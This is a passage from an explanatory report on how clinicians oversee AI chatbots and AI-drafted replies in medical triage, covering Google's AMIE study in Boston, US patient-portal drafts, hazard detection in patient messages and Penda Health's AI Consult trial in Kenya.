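None of these studies measured how often a reassuring reply keeps a seriously ill person at home, though there are individual allegations of this. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, describes a lawsuit that a Florida man filed against OpenAI in July. He had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and alleges that ChatGPT put him off seeking care and that he almost died as a result. This is only his side's account, and one lawsuit can't show how common such cases are.

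The evidence is even thinner for places with few clinicians, where an app may have no same-day appointments to offer. The Oxford participants live in a country where seeing a GP is free, CUF's patients had rapid access to private doctors, and the patients in Kenya, India and South Africa were simulated. Cotte and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold in a public health system or a poorer one.

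The effect in such places could be better or worse than in Britain. A woman who would lose a day's wages by going to a clinic has a strong reason to accept reassurance, so a wrong answer may do more harm. But the same mediocre chatbot might lead more people to get care in time where the usual alternative is a neighbour's opinion, rather than the search engines and NHS website that the Oxford control group had. To find out, a service could phone a random sample of women a few days after reassuring them and ask whether they got worse and whether they went to a clinic.

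## AMIE in Boston: a physician watching every conversation

At a primary care clinic in Boston, real patients talked to AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google research chatbot that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it at any point, whereas nobody with medical training watched the conversations in the Oxford trial. Google announced the study's publication in *The Lancet* on 8 October 2026, in a post by Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The details below come mostly from a March preprint by Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*.

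### Who took part

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits between April and November 2025. The researchers invited only adults who had a single complaint and whom triage staff had already judged not to need emergency care. They also had to be established patients of the clinic, have English as their main language and own a laptop or desktop computer. The study excluded anyone known to be pregnant and anyone with a mental health complaint, so it would have excluded a pregnant woman with a headache and blurred vision.

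Of the 114 patients who started a conversation, 100 finished it and 98 went on to see a doctor. Most of the others had technical problems, but two left because their real concern was one the study excluded. One concern was about pregnancy and the other about mental health, and neither patient had given it as the reason for the visit. A patient with an emergency could get past a clinic's screening in the same way.

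### What the supervisor could do

Each patient joined a video call and shared their screen. One of seven physicians, all specialists in adult medicine, then turned off their own camera and microphone and read along. They had instructions to stop the chat for any of four reasons:

- They were immediately concerned that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The chatbot was causing the patient significant distress.
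- They saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asked to stop.

AMIE asked about the patient's symptoms, summarised them so that the patient could correct any misunderstanding, and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with a doctor. As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient to answer questions and correct any mistakes.

Research staff then emailed the transcript, a summary and the list of diagnoses to the doctor who would see the patient up to five days after the chat, who was never the supervisor. The emails didn't always arrive in time. Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they hadn't had a chance to read the material beforehand. Doctors are therefore known to have read it before only 44 visits, or 45%. This did little harm in Boston because a physician had already spoken to every patient, but without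 a supervisor, an urgent symptom in one of those 16 transcripts would have gone unread until the appointment or later.

### No stops, but some corrections

The supervisors never stopped a conversation, but they sometimes added to what AMIE had told the patient. Brodeur and colleagues describe three cases. In one, the supervisor asked more about the symptoms and ruled out an emergency. In another, the supervisor explained which changes should prompt the patient to seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

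The published version seems to include more of these. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one hallucination and five conversations in which clinical information was added. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a total of up to six. Six in 98 is about 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%.

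Two of the three cases in the preprint concerned emergencies, so the supervisors were filling gaps in triage even though they never stopped a chat. The debrief also gave them less reason to stop one, because a physician who notices a missing question and knows she will speak to the patient in ten minutes can wait and ask it herself. The lack of stops therefore doesn't mean that the conversations would have been safe without her.

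There is better evidence that AMIE rarely told patients anything wrong. Three physicians who had not supervised the conversation later rated each transcript. No conversation had a poor median rating for the accuracy of its explanations or for its care of the patient's welfare.

### What zero in 98 can show

If each conversation has the same probability p of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in 98 conversations is (1 − p)^98. That chance is 37% if p is 1% and 5% if p is about 3%. Rates above 3% are therefore hard to reconcile with the result, but any lower rate is compatible with it. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of conversations.

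| Conversations with no stops | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 98 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row matters because the researchers changed the model halfway through. AMIE had become slow after 50 conversations, so they switched it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but each model handled only about 50 conversations, so the limit for either one alone is nearly 6%.

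These limits apply to how often supervisors stop a conversation, and a supervisor can miss a dangerous one. If supervisors notice only half of the dangerous conversations, the limit for those conversations doubles from 3% to 6%. People also tend to stop paying close attention when they watch one uneventful chat after another.

The arithmetic can't estimate how many emergencies AMIE would miss, because none of the patients was sent to emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not test how AMIE handles emergencies. Without the screening, a study of the same size would still have been too small. If 5% of patients had emergencies, as in the invented service with 50,000 messages, 98 patients would include about five. Even if AMIE recognised all five, it might still miss up to 45% of emergencies in wider use. To bring that limit below 5%, AMIE would have to recognise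 59 emergencies without missing any, and a study would need about 1,200 unscreened patients to include that many.

The patients also knew that a physician was watching, so they probably pushed back less than they would have in private. That matters because the simulated women got WhatsApp chatbots to drop their warnings by pushing back.

### Diagnoses and opinions

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was first on AMIE's list for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), among the first three for 73 (74%) and somewhere on the list for 88 (90%).

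The agreement between AMIE's lists and the final diagnoses may be partly circular. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement, and the treating doctor may have read AMIE's list before deciding. AMIE did somewhat better in these cases, although the illnesses may just have been simpler. Two of the three physicians also later judged whether AMIE's lists matched diagnoses they had helped to set.

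Physicians rated the quality of AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and those of the clinic's doctors, without being told who had produced each list. The researchers had cut the lists to the same length, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Google Research describes AMIE's diagnostic accuracy as comparable to the doctors', though the study compared quality ratings. The physicians also rated management plans, including AMIE's drafts, which nobody had shown to patients or the clinic's doctors. The two sets were rated similarly for safety, but the doctors' plans were rated more practical and better value. The doctors had the advantage of examining the patient and reading the records, and had often read AMIE's transcript too.

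AMIE's stated confidence rose during the conversation whether or not its first diagnosis was correct, so a clinic couldn't save physician time by supervising only the conversations in which AMIE reported low confidence. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence also didn't indicate whether it was right.

Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits and unhelpful in four. In 25 visits they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Some disliked having to review the same patient twice because the transcript arrived outside their preparation time. One doctor rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because, according to Hits Radio, AMIE had alarmed the patient by listing cancer as a possibility. No supervisor had stopped that chat, so a count of safety stops leaves out this kind of harm from over-triage.

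Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and stayed better after the appointment. Patients filled in the second questionnaire after the debrief, so the physician may have contributed to the improvement. Fewer than half agreed that the chatbot would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the visits went better than they would have with a paper questionnaire or with nothing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs many of its authors. Adam Rodman, one of the physicians who set the final diagnoses, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study. The researchers write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told reporters that the study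 can't show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision, which seems right.

### Guardrailed AMIE: the physician reviews later

Another design takes less of the physician's time by letting them read the case after the conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), which interviews the patient but may not give individual advice about diagnosis or treatment. It sends its proposed diagnoses and plan to an overseeing physician, who decides what to tell the patient.

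The researchers tested g-AMIE in a randomised trial of simulated text consultations, modelled on the practical exams in which medical students interview actors. They compared it with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care doctors. Both groups had to follow the same rule as g-AMIE and leave all individual advice to the overseeing physician. The overseeing physicians strongly preferred g-AMIE's consultations to those of either group, and g-AMIE followed the rule accurately.

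The rule suits software better than it suits clinicians. Doctors rarely interview patients by typing or have to withhold their opinions during an interview. The trial is good evidence that g-AMIE can prepare a case for someone else to decide, but it doesn't show that g-AMIE would outperform the same doctors in an ordinary consultation.

A well-prepared case can also be harder to check. The Sankara eye surgeons left most AI drafts unchanged, and US clinicians who approve AI-drafted replies to patients face the same temptation to accept a draft as written. An overseeing physician who likes g-AMIE's summaries may start to read only those, and would then miss any symptom that g-AMIE left out.

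### Physician minutes per patient

The time saved by reviewing conversations later depends on how long they last. Suppose a chat takes 20 minutes, the debrief takes 5, and reading and deciding a g-AMIE case takes 10.

| | Live supervision | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| Physician minutes per patient | 25 | 10 |
| Patients per eight-hour shift | 19 | 48 |
| Physician hours for 50,000 patients | 20,833 | 8,333 |

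On these assumptions, later review saves 60% of the physician's time. The saving is larger when patients type slowly, because a live supervisor has to wait for them to type and a later reviewer does not. The Boston supervisors reported that older patients often needed long conversations, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had long medical histories and medication lists.

The real difference may be larger, because the supervisor's 25 minutes in Boston came on top of an ordinary appointment with another doctor. A physician who reviews a g-AMIE case makes the decision and could settle some cases without an appointment.

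Both designs still take far too much clinician time for a service like Noora Health's. In the invented service, nurses who opened only the flagged messages needed, at the higher threshold, about a fifteenth of the hours that later review would take for the same number of patients. If one physician watched four live chats at once, with the same debrief, live supervision would take 10 minutes per patient, the same as later review. But nobody in Boston tested how much a supervisor misses when watching several chats at once.

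### Emergencies that can't wait for a reviewer

Later review fails when a patient's condition worsens before a clinician reaches the case. A stroke, a severe asthma attack or heavy bleeding can do permanent damage within an hour or two, and CataractBot's surgeons often took longer than that to check an answer. Someone who has just told g-AMIE about chest pain shouldn't have to wait for a physician to approve advice to call an ambulance. The ban on individual advice therefore needs an exception for emergencies, and the software has to decide when that exception applies.

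Software can also move a worrying case to the front of the queue, but not if it mistakes a slowly developing asthma attack for a routine complaint. A supervisor watching live might notice the mistake during the conversation.

Some emergencies never reach the reviewer in a recognisable form. If a patient with a terrible headache didn't mention that it had come on suddenly, as happened in the Oxford trial, and g-AMIE didn't ask, the physician would have to think of the question and then contact the patient. The Boston supervisor who wanted to rule out an emergency could ask straight away. A service that reviews only completed cases will also miss patients who become too ill to finish the conversation.

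A time limit on physician review would reduce some of these risks. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan Health. A physician must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. That is soon enough to correct bad advice about most symptoms, but it requires physicians to be on duty whenever the chatbot is available.

Video might help with signs that patients don't think to type. In August, Palepu (2026) described a version of AMIE that interprets video and audio during a call, which could include signs such as laboured breathing. So far Google has reported testing it only in simulated consultations with actors. Google has also launched a nationwide study of AI in real-world virtual care. If that study includes patients who haven't already been screened for emergencies, it could begin to measure how many emergencies the software misses.

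## Patient portal messages in the United States: AI drafts that clinicians approve

Most US health systems let patients write to their care team through a portal, a website or app connected to their health record. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems now use generative AI to help with the replies. An LLM drafts a reply, and a clinician sends it as it is, edits it or replaces it. The clinician usually has only the message, the record and the draft, whereas the physicians who supervised AMIE in Boston followed whole conversations and could question the patient immediately afterwards.

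### From the message to the reply

In many practices, portal messages first go to a shared team inbox. Software may sort them by topic or urgency, but according to *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, someone on the team still has to read each message and judge its urgency. When a clinician opens a message, the LLM's draft reply appears below it.

JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that portal messages rose from 0.99 to 2.50 per patient per year between 2020 and 2025. Office visits rose by 17% over the same period, so the messages added to clinicians' work instead of replacing visits.

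The pregnant woman with a headache and blurred vision might write through a portal on a Friday evening. The quality of the draft makes no difference if nobody opens her message until Monday, but it matters a great deal if a nurse opens it within minutes, because the nurse may approve and send a draft that gives friendly advice about headaches.

### Urgent messages in a routine queue

Health systems tell patients not to use portals for emergencies, but some patients still do. *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication* found an urgent medical matter in 3 of 70 message threads from the Department of Veterans Affairs health system. With so few threads, the true share could be from about 1% to 12%. Many organisations assume the share is zero and allow staff 24 to 72 hours to deal with a message.

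In *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, the slowest 1% of first replies took more than 17,065 minutes, or nearly 12 days. That figure covers all kinds of messages, so it doesn't show how long urgent ones waited.

The staff who sort messages may also respond to how a patient writes. According to epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026), a nurse or medical assistant often decides within seconds whether a message needs the doctor. Medical Economics reports that, in the 3.6 million messages analyzed for the study behind that article, doctors personally answered 38.7% of those that opened with the doctor's last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting. A nurse's reply may be just as good, and patients who greet their doctor by name may know the doctor better. Still, a frightened patient who skips the greeting shouldn't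 be less likely to reach a doctor.

Software can look for urgent messages before anyone opens them. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* describes a programme that labels messages by content so that a regional team can review possible emergencies sooner. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a routing classifier in live use that shortened response times. But software detects some kinds of danger much more reliably than others.

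### A crisis detector that worked

*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the clearest successes, software that looks for chat messages about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or threats to kill someone on a national online mental health service. The software first sets aside messages that contain no phrases from a long list of crisis phrases. A simple statistical model then estimates the probability that each remaining message is a crisis, and the software sends anything above 1% to a team of crisis specialists. If the estimates are accurate, using that threshold amounts to counting a missed crisis as 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

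In October 2022 the service received 102,471 messages, of which about one in 200 was a crisis. The researchers report a sensitivity of 97.5% and a precision of 66%, which means about two in three flagged messages were real crises. These rates imply roughly 25 flags a day, which a small team can handle.

The sensitivity may be overstated. In their error analysis, the researchers count four crisis messages that the phrase list wrongly set aside, but their table of message characteristics lists 28. If 28 is correct, the system caught about 93% of crises.

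Specialists took a median of 8 to 13 minutes to triage flagged messages, depending on the day. Most of that time passed before the software posted the message, after which a specialist usually responded within a minute. Before the system existed, response times averaged more than nine hours, but that average covered all chat messages, not just crises. The system probably made responses to people in crisis much faster, though nobody measured this directly.

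### Messages from Medicaid patients

Broader kinds of danger are much harder to detect. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested software on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard, such as a heart problem, a pregnancy complication or worsening drug use. Although these were not portal messages, they raise the same sorting problem.

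| System | Hazards flagged (of 165) | Other messages flagged (of 1,835) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 (2%) | 10 (1%) | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 (30%) | 237 (13%) | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 (32%) | 252 (14%) | 17% |
| High-sensitivity screen | 141 (85%) | 1,317 (72%) | 10% |
| Review if at least 2 of 13 systems flag the message | 155 (94%) | 1,601 (87%) | 9% |

The LLMs missed at least two-thirds of the hazards, although they were instructed to err towards escalation. Adding eight labelled examples to the prompt made GPT-5.5 and Claude miss even more hazards.

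The results in the last two rows are barely useful, although they look better. The high-sensitivity screen found 85% of the hazards, but it flagged 73% of all messages, and a nurse who opened that many at random would expect to find 73% of the hazards. A flagged message had about a 10% chance of being a hazard, compared with 8% for any message in the test.

The physicians agreed closely on which messages were hazards, so the task was reasonably clear. But even the classifiers trained on physicians' labels did little better than chance. They had only 570 training examples, and more might help. The crisis detector also used a simple statistical model, so its success probably had more to do with an easier task than a better model. People in a mental health crisis often use recognisable phrases, whereas a message about a heart problem may mention only tiredness.

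Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested small or inexpensive LLMs on 300 questions from a public medical website. The models chose between four routes for each question: self-care, a scheduled visit, clinician review within 24–48 hours, or emergency care. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, recognised 17 of the 26 emergencies and sent the other nine for clinician review within 24–48 hours, which would be too late for an emergency such as a stroke.

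Zhou and Li also tried accepting a label automatically whenever two models agreed on it. This worked fairly well for self-care, but when two models agreed that a message needed urgent review, they were right only about a quarter of the time. A practice could perhaps use agreement to move minor questions down the queue, but someone would still need to check the urgent ones. This conclusion is tentative because two researchers set the correct labels without a clinician, starting from labels that another LLM had suggested.

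### What the drafts leave out

In a 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, researchers at Mass General Brigham had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so that figure is mainly of historical interest. The 2024 study also found that the drafts explained more than physicians' replies did but gave fewer direct instructions. TechTarget reports that the researchers wanted clinicians to add those instructions before replying.

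A larger analysis from Dartmouth College, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), found a related weakness. The researchers collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural health system. They used most of these to train models, and compared LLM drafts with clinicians' replies on 700 messages. This table shows how often replies contained each kind of content. The first LLM column covers models given minimal instructions, and the second covers the same models given a prompt describing eight things that clinicians' replies often include.

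| Content of the reply | Clinicians | LLMs, minimal instructions | LLMs, prompt with eight themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 26% |
| Question about medicines | 30% | 5% | 13% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 94% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 79% |
| What to do if things get worse | 22% | 18% | 18% |

When given minimal instructions, the models almost always offered an assessment and almost never asked about symptoms. In an example from Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote about persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested changing her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

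Patients often leave important details out of their first message, as participants in the Oxford trial did, so a draft reply that doesn't ask for those details can miss an emergency. A missing question is also harder to notice than a wrong sentence, because a nurse can see a wrong dose in the draft but has to think of asking about pregnancy herself.

The gap is probably smaller in practice than these figures suggest. The models tested were small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and larger commercial models may ask more questions. Many of the clinicians' replies came from paid experts whose guidance listed questions among the things to include, so busy clinicians may ask them less than 36% of the time.

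Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best AI drafts would reduce clinicians' editing by about a quarter, roughly as much as a draft by another clinician would. Clinicians answer the same message in different ways, so a draft that needs heavy editing isn't necessarily unsafe.

### Four planted errors

Whether these weaknesses reach patients depends on the clinician who approves the draft. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) that tested this check. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area worked through a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

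- One had a typing error in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. According to Medical Economics, only five flagged the ketoacidosis draft.

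Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits to check whether clinicians are reviewing drafts would wrongly record these physicians as having reviewed them carefully.

Afterwards, 95% of the 20 physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. All but one had sent at least one of the AI's errors, so at least 17 said they trusted the AI after sending one.

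Biro and colleagues suggest that the correct drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. The experiment can't confirm this, because it had no group who answered the same messages without drafts. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. No real patients were at stake, which may also have made the physicians less careful. The miss rate was 65%, but with only 20 participants, the true rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. Even a 43% miss rate would be alarming for a check that is supposed to make the drafts safe.

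### Why better drafts can weaken the check

Clinicians have so far ignored most drafts in live pilots. They used 12% in a pilot by English and colleagues, 20% in one by Garcia and colleagues, and 17.5% in one by Afshar and colleagues, all included in the review by Hu and colleagues. Use in the Afshar pilot later rose to 35.8%, after nurses joined. Clinicians in that pilot sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, a far smaller share than in Biro's simulation.

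As drafts improve, clinicians will probably use more of them and find fewer mistakes when they check. If 7% of drafts were dangerous, a physician who reads 50 a day would see three or four dangerous ones daily. At 0.5%, the same physician would see one every four days. It is hard to keep checking closely for errors that rare, especially with a full inbox.

A greater number of dangerous replies could therefore reach patients even though each draft is safer. Here is a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 messages a week. The first column uses rates from Garcia's pilot, the GPT-4 study and Biro's experiment, and the second is invented.

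| | Current drafts | Better drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that clinicians use | 20% | 80% |
| Drafts that are dangerous | 7% | 3% |
| Dangerous drafts that clinicians fail to correct | 67% | 80% |
| Dangerous AI-drafted replies sent | 9 | 19 |

The number doubles, mostly because clinicians use four times as many drafts. But clinicians also make mistakes when they write replies themselves. If 2% of those replies are dangerous, they add 16 in the first column and 4 in the second, for totals of 25 and 23. Better drafts would then leave patients about as safe as before, even with a weaker check. This estimate may be pessimistic, since clinicians probably discard dangerous drafts more often than safe ones. The Sankara eye surgeons in India also produced fewer harmful answers when they edited drafts than when they wrote from scratch.

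Pressure to save time could further weaken clinicians' review of the drafts. In a 2024 pilot by Tai-Seale and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. Garcia and colleagues found no change in time, although clinicians felt less burdened. If a hospital buys the software to save time and expects clinicians to answer more messages per hour, the easiest way to keep up is to read the drafts less carefully.

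### Remedies so far

Most of the remedies that researchers have tested improve the draft rather than clinicians' review of it. The simplest is to change the prompt, which made drafts ask about symptoms far more often in the Dartmouth analysis. Training the models on improved replies, a more elaborate method, raised the share of drafts with such a question only a little further, to 29%, but it also cut the share with a medical assessment to 28%, which would leave clinicians less unwanted text to delete. Training the models only to imitate past replies left the share of drafts that asked about symptoms at 2%.

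These changes should help with cases like that of the woman with nausea, but they don't show whether a clinician would catch a draft that still leaves out a necessary question. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, giving clinicians short prompts about what to cover instead of finished text. Clinicians would then at least have to write the answer themselves.

A hospital could also hold back the draft when software flags a message as urgent, so the clinician reads the message without a reassuring answer below it. This would do little for emergencies the software misses. To measure how often clinicians catch faulty drafts, a hospital could occasionally insert one, as Biro and colleagues did, and block it from reaching the patient if the clinician approves it.

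### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics and hospitals to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and include instructions for contacting a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message, so the usual portal reply carries no disclaimer.

AB 3030's exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians take real responsibility for the drafts they review. Biro's experiment shows that this assumption can be weak. The law doesn't specify how carefully a doctor must read a draft. If a California doctor read the ketoacidosis draft and sent it unchanged, the child's parents would get no disclaimer, even though an LLM wrote the whole message.

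There is still a reasonable case for the exemption, because it gives hospitals a reason to keep a clinician involved and a label on every reply might lead patients to dismiss good advice. In a survey experiment by Cavalier and colleagues, included in the review by Hu and colleagues, satisfaction fell slightly when people learned that AI had helped to write a reply. The experiment didn't test whether a label makes patients more likely to question wrong advice. Without a label, patients may have no reason to suspect that AI was involved. In a study by Yan and colleagues, also included in the review, patient advisers couldn't tell whether AI or a person had written the message in 76% of cases.

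The disclaimer will matter more if portals start sending AI answers directly to patients. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant tested at UC San Diego that explains test results without a clinician reading its answers first. One patient with several colon polyps asked it how worried to be. Of the participants who answered a question about using the assistant again, 77% said they would be very or extremely likely to do so. But the researchers did not log the assistant's answers or check them systematically for unsafe advice, so they can't tell whether it reassured anyone who needed to see a doctor.

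## Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria: health workers who receive AI advice

In Kenya, patients whom a chatbot refers to a clinic will often see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. In an understaffed public clinic in Nigeria, patients may see a community health extension worker, whose three-year diploma covers prevention, basic treatment and referral. Researchers in both countries have tested how these staff use advice from an LLM. As with portal drafts in the United States, a person makes the final decision, but these health workers have less training than physicians and see the patient in person.

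### AI Consult: green, yellow and red

Penda Health, a private social enterprise, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Its clinical officers type their notes into an electronic record, and a tool called AI Consult uses an LLM to check the notes.

In the first version, launched in February 2024, the clinical officer had to press a button to ask for feedback. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that staff used it in 21.7% of consultations over eight months, with use rising from 4% to 47%. According to the study, overconfidence leads clinicians to underuse a tool like this. That is a serious weakness in a safety check, because a clinician who is confidently wrong won't ask for help.

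*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which runs automatically. Each time the clinical officer completes and leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

- Green is a tick, meaning no concerns.
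- Yellow is a bell, meaning moderate concerns, which the clinical officer can open or leave.
- Red is a pop-up about a critical concern, which the clinical officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinical officer can still disregard the advice, whatever its colour.

The three colours act as two escalation thresholds, but Penda sets them with written instructions and examples instead of probabilities. Missing vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, trigger a red alert because so many later decisions depend on them. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first, but Penda relaxed that rule because staff would have had to change how they write notes too much to follow all of those alerts.

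A yellow alert can still be important. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, at first thought he had a cold. She could have left the yellow alert unopened, but she read its advice to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

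### Getting staff to heed the alerts

Penda gave the new version to about half of its clinicians in early 2025. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 patient visits handled by 106 clinicians, some with the tool and some without it. Physicians who reviewed notes from the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

Much of the work went into getting clinicians to use the advice. Penda first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda solved this by checking each field as the clinician left it. Engineers also fixed a fault that checked half-written notes whenever a clinician acknowledged a red alert, which produced another red alert. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models partly because clinicians don't use advice that arrives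 late.

After an induction period, Penda also began actively encouraging staff to use the tool, and the tool's effect grew. The earlier mixed-methods study likewise recommended clinical champions, staff who promote a tool to their colleagues. The share of AI-group visits whose first result was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them. Clinicians may also have been learning which details the software checks for in the notes.

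The size of the improvement is uncertain. UCSF CODEX's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that unusually high baseline error rates may have inflated it. The published figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool, so their standard was demanding. Employees of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of those in the group without it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

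### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI Consult benefits patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with it (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or was harmed by something like a missed diagnosis or a late referral.

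Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But after the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the tool may have made no difference.

The two results can disagree if one group had a larger share of high-risk patients. In this invented example, one of two clinics sees sicker people.

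| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

In each clinic, the AI group's failure rate is a quarter lower than the other group's. Its combined rate is higher only because most of its patients came from the clinic with sicker people, an effect called Simpson's paradox.

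Something similar probably happened in Kenya. The researchers randomised clinical officers rather than patients, so a few busy officers could make one group much larger than the other at a clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, the AI group had 1,088 patients and the control group 401, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of 16 clinics, though each estimate was very uncertain.

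Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The AI group had eight more failures than the control group, but the 23% is an adjusted estimate of what would have happened if the groups had been alike, which makes it the fairer comparison.

The trial was also too small to settle the question. The researchers designed it to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. These were only about 1% of all patients, but each group had around 100 failures, so a few unrecorded ones could shift the estimate.

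The trial provides even less evidence about emergencies, because it excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral. Its definition of failure could also include good escalation. If a clinical officer told a mother which signs meant her child needed hospital care, and she took the child in time, the hospital visit could count as unplanned higher-level care and therefore as a failure. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital, too few to compare the groups.

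A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the AI group's notes higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, with adjusted odds ratios of about 1.7 for all three. Clinical officers could copy text from the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the higher ratings may reflect better writing rather than better care. The researchers found no clear difference in how well staff prescribed antibiotics, treated high blood pressure or recognised malnutrition. The model cost four cents a patient, less than the roughly 15 cents the AI group saved on antibiotics.

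### A thousand red alerts

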